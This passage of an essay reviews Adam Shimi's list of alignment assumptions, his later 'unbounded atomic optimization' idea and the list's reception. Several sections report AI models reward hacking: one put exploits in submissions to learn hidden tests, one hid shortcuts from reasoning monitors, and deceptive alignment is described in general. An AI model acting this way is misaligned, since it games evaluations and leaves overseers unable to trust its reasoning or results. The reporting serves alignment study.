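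The shared record is also not a side channel in the strict sense, because the agents were supposed to read it. Højmark and colleagues describe a closer match, from the evaluation organization METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model's intermediate submissions were only supposed to carry answers to the evaluator, but the model put exploits in them that revealed information about a hidden set of tests.

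### The Newtonian assumption

The Newtonian assumption is that a system reacts to an intervention in a straightforward, predictable way. Someone who knows the forces on a billiard ball can calculate where it will go. Shimi thinks alignment researchers can't count on such reactions, because strong optimization, when blocked, "channels itself through different paths towards the same convergent results."

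Shimi's example from medicine is cancer treatment. Cells rely on signaling pathways, chains of molecules that pass on instructions such as when to grow. If a drug blocks only some of these pathways, the tumor may adapt by using others. In some colon cancers, blocking a growth protein called BRAF removes a brake on another pathway, which then keeps the cells growing, so doctors have combined drugs that target both. His other comparison is with social science, where predictions and policies can change the society they describe or govern. For example, if many people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they can cause a run that makes it fail.

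His AI example is deceptive alignment, an idea from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A model with an aim of its own might work out that its developers will change it if it misbehaves, and so behave well during training and pursue its aim later. Developers who punish bad behavior would see the improvement they expected, even though their intervention had failed.

Shimi was unhappy with the name "Newtonian" and asked readers for a better one. Robert Kirk, a commenter, asked which of two things he meant. The first was that AI training and the world form a complex system, where the obvious effects of an intervention may not occur or may matter less than its side effects. The second, narrower idea was that strong optimization will find a path if one exists, so blocking only some paths is useless, and may be harmful if the remaining paths are worse. Shimi replied that the complexity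 description pointed at the same thing, "although still in a confusing way". He then restated the assumption as the belief that one can predict an intervention's result without understanding the internal mechanism in detail, because the mechanism is straightforward.

Kirk suggested the names "Simple Dynamics" or "Predictable Dynamics". A colleague of Shimi's had proposed "linear", which he turned down because Newtonian physics isn't linear. Another commenter proposed "Thermodynamic", since thermodynamics predicts the behavior of a gas from a few summary figures such as temperature and pressure. Yet another thought Shimi was really trying to describe the agency, self-interest and intentions of AI systems.

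These readings have different implications. A complex system such as the weather is hard to predict, but it has no tendency to undo what people do to it. Even Newton's laws can produce unpredictable motion, since three bodies attracting one another by gravity can move chaotically. Shimi's reply to Kirk is about knowledge. Someone who opens a window in a cold week and finds the room no colder will be puzzled until they learn about the thermostat. Rerouting, where an optimizer reaches the same result another way, is almost the reverse of the problem of complexity, because the result may be easy to predict even if the path is not. Rerouting doesn't require agency, since tumors do it without intending anything. Agency adds foresight, which deceptive alignment requires because the model adapts before the developers intervene.

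Rerouting is the most useful of these meanings and best fits Shimi's phrase about convergent results. Unlike the others, it also implies that we should ask of any safety measure what else would produce the same reward.

Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. A simple expectation would be that a model penalized for planning shortcuts takes fewer of them. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),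 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The 61% is a fall in the frequency of certain terms, so it overstates the fall in disclosure. The share of shortcuts disclosed fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects a similar rise in their number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. On that rough estimate, the penalty hardly reduced the number of disclosed shortcuts, from about 89 to 80, while the number of undisclosed ones quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

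In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training rewards any output that avoids the penalty and still scores well, and leaving out mentions of shortcuts does both, so the omission may have come from the training process itself. The run was also small and separate from the training of any model that Google released.

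The outcome should not have been a surprise by 2026. Vaid recounts that in 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues reported rewarding agents for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Google cites its own accident as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A non-Newtonian reaction can therefore be predictable once researchers have seen it happen and survived.

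### Whether the three are independent

Shimi says that openness (the failure of closedness) and non-Newtonian reactions both undermine relaxed ergodicity, because they give probabilities more ways to shift. The examples support this, since the timing trick gives an attacker a quick route to the password that the analysis on paper had ruled out, and penalizing one route to a reward makes another more common.

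The assumptions can also fail separately. Peters's bet is a closed system with simple rules, and averaging still misleads nearly every player. The password program isn't closed but is perfectly stable, and a real attacker relies on that stability when averaging many measurements to remove the noise. A room with a thermostat resists interference, yet its temperature tomorrow is easy to predict from its temperature today. This is a small problem for Shimi's claim, since rerouting can make the future more stable as well as less. Rerouting undermines predictions about interventions more directly than predictions about where the system will end up.

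The assumptions are therefore logically independent, but Shimi doubts all of them in alignment for the same reason. Strong optimization makes rare outcomes common, exploits what a model of the situation omits, and gets around obstacles. If AI systems optimize weakly, or people manage to keep them weak, most of his case against these assumptions weakens. For someone already convinced that strong optimization is coming, the three doubts aren't three separate pieces of evidence. Shimi partly recognized the overlap, since he treated closedness and the Newtonian assumption as a single item until he split them while writing.

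It was still worth separating the assumptions, because their remedies differ. Given Vaid's finding, developers should test agents together with the records and instructions they will have in use. That wouldn't have prevented Google's accident, where the problem was what the training rewarded. Neither that testing nor a change to the rewards would show a developer how far a model will have drifted by the end of a training run.

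## What vigilance asks of researchers, and how the post was received

Researchers need to know which assumption their work relies on before they can address it, because the remedies differ. In different parts of the post, Shimi says they can argue that the assumption holds or that they can safely ignore its failure. Otherwise, they can solve the problem without the assumption or enforce it. These last two are among the options he gives for a missing limit, and an appendix extends them to all six assumptions.

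Shimi doesn't ask anyone to make the problem harder than it is. Solving an easier problem is fine if it is a step toward the real one, but otherwise he thinks it leads to inadequate solutions and too much confidence in them.

Suppose a company tests one AI agent, finds that it rarely cheats, and plans to release a thousand copies that can read each other's work. The test relies on closedness. The company could defend that assumption by showing that what the agents read doesn't affect whether they cheat. It could also avoid the assumption by testing the agents together, or make it true by hiding each agent's work from the others. Testing a single agent would still be a sensible start if the company then tested groups.

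Shimi never works through a piece of alignment research like this. He doesn't explain how to find the assumptions hidden in an argument, how strong a defense each one needs, or how researchers could tell whether vigilance had improved their work. He also doesn't name a paper that went wrong by relying on one of the six. He even says that most people in alignment acknowledge the problem with direct access. He gives good reasons to think that unnoticed assumptions would do damage, but little evidence that researchers often fail to notice them.

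He had three uses in mind for the list. People who disagree about AI risk could work out which assumption divides them, and newcomers could learn to avoid some of the field's traps. He also wanted a set of open problems to keep in mind while reading about the history of science and technology. The last idea came from the physicist Richard Feynman, who, according to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, advised people to keep a dozen favorite problems in mind and try every new trick on all of them. Most tricks would fail, but an occasional hit would make the person look like a genius.

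The list seems fairly good at locating disagreements. For example, Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Their dispute about that try is therefore closer to one about direct access and relaxed ergodicity, even though it sounds like one about iteration.

In a footnote, Shimi considers that alignment may be impossible. If researchers found good reasons to think so, he would want them to spell the reasons out, check them, and use them to persuade everyone to stop "the race to extinction."

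### A question or a verdict

In the body of the post, Shimi asks readers only to grapple with the assumptions. He is much less neutral in the appendix, which he presents as Conjecture's view, and says the company expected all six assumptions to "break by default."

The two statements are compatible, since someone can hold a firm view and still ask others only to think about the question. But a reader who only has to consider boundedness can weigh the arguments on both sides, while one who accepts that it fails by default needs a positive argument before relying on it. The list is closer to the appendix's position, because under each assumption Shimi gives reasons to doubt it in alignment and never a reason to keep it.

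One commenter under Shimi's post couldn't tell whether the listed assumptions belonged to AI developers, alignment researchers, the AI systems themselves, or the people the systems should be aligned with. The commenter blamed the words "Here is my current list", which made the assumptions sound like Shimi's own. After reading the whole post, the commenter concluded that they were standard assumptions of science that don't apply in AI safety. Even this careful reader came away with the appendix's view, which is stronger than the claim Shimi asks readers to accept.

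The commenter suggested calling the items "epistemic complications" or "challenges" and inverting their names, so that "boundedness" would become "unboundedness" and "direct access" would become "lack of direct access". The commenter also pointed out that Shimi sometimes slipped into this way of talking himself. The inverted names are easier to understand, but they presuppose that the problem lacks these properties, which is what a researcher needs to check. The original names are therefore better for a checklist, and the inverted ones would suit the appendix.

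### Unbounded atomic optimization

On 29 July 2022, less than eight weeks after publishing the list, Shimi described the hard problem much more briefly in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*. He called it "unbounded atomic optimization" (UAO), meaning optimization that is finite but has no known limit, and that nobody can interrupt in practice. Both adjectives describe the failure of an assumption, much as the commenter had wanted.

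Whether an AI counts as "unbounded" here depends partly on what people know. If someone found a reliable estimate of how much an AI could do to the world, it would count as bounded, even though the AI itself had not changed.

Shimi noticed that scenarios of AI catastrophe differ greatly in their details but have a similar outline. In some, an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can react. In others, people have time to see what is happening but fail to reach the worldwide agreement needed to stop it. Competition can also push companies to use systems they don't understand, which makes it hard to check what a system is doing before it has finished. So someone who finds rapid self-improvement implausible has answered only one version of the argument.

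Shimi correctly infers that UAO is at least as probable as any single scenario that includes it. If three mutually exclusive scenarios have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the chance that one of them happens is 9%. But he is inconsistent about what UAO implies. He writes that "as long as we have it, we're in trouble", and later that UAO is not enough, because most scenarios also depend on what the AI is aiming at.

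Shimi's example is an AI told to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, which he says is about twice the current number. The AI can meet this modest goal without filling the universe with paperclips. But the instruction is loose enough that many worlds nobody wants would satisfy it. He also requires that the AI reach the target with high probability and that production stay there afterwards.

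Invented figures can show how much these demands matter. If ordinary factories would meet the target in 99% of years, with each year independent of the others, the chance of meeting it every year for a century is about 37% (0.99^100). To raise that chance to 99%, the AI would have to cut the yearly risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. It would have to prepare for wars, steel shortages, and people who decide they have enough paperclips. As the AI becomes more powerful, it puts more of its effort into guaranteeing that the target is met. Shimi imagines it restructuring the Earth for paperclip production, with no humans around to interfere.

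The example is a good argument against assuming that a modest goal is a safe one. The argument works only if the AI keeps trying to make success more certain and more permanent, however certain it already is. An AI that stopped once it was 95% sure of this year's output would have no incentive to do this. One way Shimi suggests challenging the argument is to ask whether realistic goals have the properties it requires.

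The essay also changes his account of what makes alignment unique. In June it was the combined failure of six assumptions. In July the researcher Alex Flint's question was how aligning an AI differs from aligning other things, such as a society. His answer needed only two conditions, that the power to change the world has no known limit and that people can't step in to correct mistakes in time. A society may meet the first condition, but it changes slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Cathedral builders could also repair cracks that appeared over decades. Two conditions are much easier to check against other fields than six. For example, a nuclear exchange might be impossible to stop once it had started, but planners can put a rough limit on the damage by counting warheads.

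Shimi calls UAO a "productive mistake". He says its main distortion is that it assumes the problem is hard. AI might improve in steps small enough for people to adapt between them, in which case its optimization wouldn't be atomic. Christiano expects gradual progress, which is close to this. Shimi doubted such simplifications, which he thought looked more like wishful thinking than arguments. This was a less open attitude than he had asked of his readers in June.

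One reader found the concept useful but disliked the word "atomic", because it only made people ask what it meant. When explaining the idea to others, this reader said "unbounded, uninterruptible optimization" instead. That phrase seems better, partly because "atomic" suggests something small. The word is also misleading because in distributed computing, no other process can observe an atomic operation when it is half finished, whereas in the slower scenarios people can watch the whole optimization happen and still fail to agree on stopping it.

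### From the list to helping researchers

By September 2022 Shimi was working with Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux as Conjecture's epistemology team. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admitted that the team had failed to make its theory of impact clear, either to itself or to sympathetic outside reviewers. It had not explained how better models of the way people produce knowledge would quickly improve alignment research, and Conjecture expected to have only 5 to 15 years.

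The team had interviewed a few alignment researchers about what slowed them down. Running experiments came up most often, followed by formalizing intuitions, combining scattered insights, and proving theorems. The team thought that none of these was strictly necessary. Einstein worked out relativity from known laws of physics without new experiments, and Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them.

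Shimi suspected that researchers were sometimes stuck because of a "cached methodology", a way of doing research that they have stopped noticing they follow. For example, someone who thinks experiments exist only to refute hypotheses may never run one just to explore. His remedy borrows a metaphor from Bachelard, who compared exposing such habits to psychoanalysis. The team would ask researchers what they were trying to achieve and which habits they followed, then look for alternatives in the history of science. It would also ask what purpose an old habit served before replacing it, since bad advice could slow a researcher down.

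This provides some of what was missing in June, since there is now a rough procedure involving actual researchers. The historical argument is less convincing. Einstein's success shows that people can sometimes do without new experiments, but not that others are likely to succeed without them. Shimi himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning to remember the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

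By this time, Shimi was mentioning the six assumptions only as a group, as simplifying assumptions that "cannot be assumed for alignment". The appendix takes the same position but includes the word "default". He also applied his historical cases to the four complaints from the interviews rather than to the six assumptions, so he wasn't using the list as he had planned to when he cited Feynman.

The team intended to try the method on Conjecture's interpretability researchers and on the participants in Refine, an incubator Shimi ran at the company. Refine was the most direct trial of the list as a teaching aid. Its first week of readings, discussions and exercises covered epistemological vigilance, among other topics, according to Shimi's *Refine's First Blog Post Day* (2022).

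Refine's goal was to produce researchers with radically different approaches to alignment. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reported that none of the five participants had met it. Two were pursuing research ideas not very different from established ones, and a third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to build more skills before working directly on alignment.

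Shimi thought that he had recruited from too narrow a set of online communities and hadn't selected strictly enough for the traits that independent researchers need. The program mostly consisted of discussing UAO and epistemological vigilance and giving feedback on ideas. He now thought that participants should have started with explicit exercises, a search for holes in existing models of alignment, and a broad tour of current research. This suggests that newcomers needed something to do with the list besides discuss it.

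The program did better by other measures. Participants published around 25 posts, and all of the participants said they would highly recommend the program. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep model of the problem by the end, though others gave negative feedback. The program had five participants, some of whom already worked in alignment, and no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell how much the list contributed.

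Shimi planned no second cohort, partly because he considered the epistemology team's work more fundamental and more neglected. (*Refine*, a reference page by Ruby and Bagiński last updated in November 2025, describes the incubator in the past tense.) He did share some ideas with SERI MATS, another training program for alignment researchers. The ones he mentions concern the value of productive mistakes and how untidy most scientific progress has been; he doesn't mention the six assumptions.

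Conjecture's leaders were also disappointed. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, credited the epistemology team with clarifying much of the company's strategy. But they concluded that its work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it." They judged the other teams about as harshly, writing that most of the company's efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed in a comment. Shimi's list was roughly meant to point at the hard problem, so the verdict counts less against the June post than against the hope that better epistemology would soon speed up research.

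Conjecture still planned to combine work on epistemology, interpretability, language models and research tools. In February 2023 it announced a new main safety proposal, cognitive emulation. The company's *Latest Articles* page describes the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which Conjecture considered a simpler step toward a full solution. This resembles Shimi's option of enforcing a bound, but it doesn't prove that his post influenced the proposal, because his list had come out of discussions at Conjecture.

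### What other writers did with the list

Some early readers used the post much as Shimi had hoped. One bookmarked it to come back periodically and check their own assumptions. Another, Gordon Seidoh Worley, thought unexamined assumptions could produce both false negatives and false positives in attempts to build aligned AI. He worried more about the false positives, presumably cases where people accept a system as aligned when it isn't.

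The post had a modest readership. In September 2025 it had a score of 25 on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, with 11 comments and 17 mentions elsewhere. A July 2026 list, which also includes comments and duplicate copies on another forum, has 28 links to the post. About a third come from Shimi's own later posts. All but four of the links date from 2022, and the latest comes from a December 2023 ranking of posts by number of links received.

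Most of the attention went to posts that linked to Shimi's. *Simulators*, an essay on how to think about language models, had a score of 141 on the Alignment Forum in September 2025. Like Shimi's post, it came from Conjecture, so the link isn't much evidence that the list had spread. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field that took Thomas and Eli about 75 hours, had 415 points on LessWrong by July 2026. It makes sense for a survey like that to link to a research group's publications whether or not its authors find them useful. *Alignment's phlogiston*, published the same month, had only 15 points. Its title refers to a substance that chemists once used to explain burning, which suggests a closer interest in the history of science.

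The clearest use of the list by someone outside Conjecture was in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (April 2023). The letter argued that independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science, partly because of the "epistemic complications" that Shimi had described. The commenter had proposed this name for the list, and the letter's author linked to their own comment under Shimi's post, so the two are almost certainly the same person.

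The author also pointed out, as Shimi had not, that researchers inside AI labs can experiment and iterate more, which partly relieves some of the complications. Independent researchers usually can't afford to. On this view, how badly direct access and iteration fail depends partly on where someone works. The labs' advantage applies only to systems they can already test safely, so it doesn't solve the problem of a first critical try. The point is still useful, and it brings in the researcher's own position, which Bourdieu and colleagues thought a vigilant researcher should examine.

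The letter's author wanted SERI MATS to hold many more seminars on philosophy of science and research strategy. One critic replied that the letter was "just wrong" in several ways. The critic argued that engineering teaches people to reason concretely about complex systems, and that software engineers can run experiments so quickly that it is harder for them to be wrong. The author answered that smart people learn from the mistakes of others, and that reading about failures would teach alignment theorists more than years of engineering practice. The two were disagreeing about the value of iteration, though neither connected the dispute to Shimi's list.

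A representative of the program replied that it already ran workshops on research strategy and considered strong epistemology part of good research. The letter's author was pleased that the program already did most of what the letter suggested. They then discussed another of Shimi's claims, that alignment needs far more conceptual approaches than it has. The letter's author thought five to seven would be about right, given limited resources and time, while the representative had more sympathy for Shimi's view. Nobody in the exchange examined any of the six assumptions.
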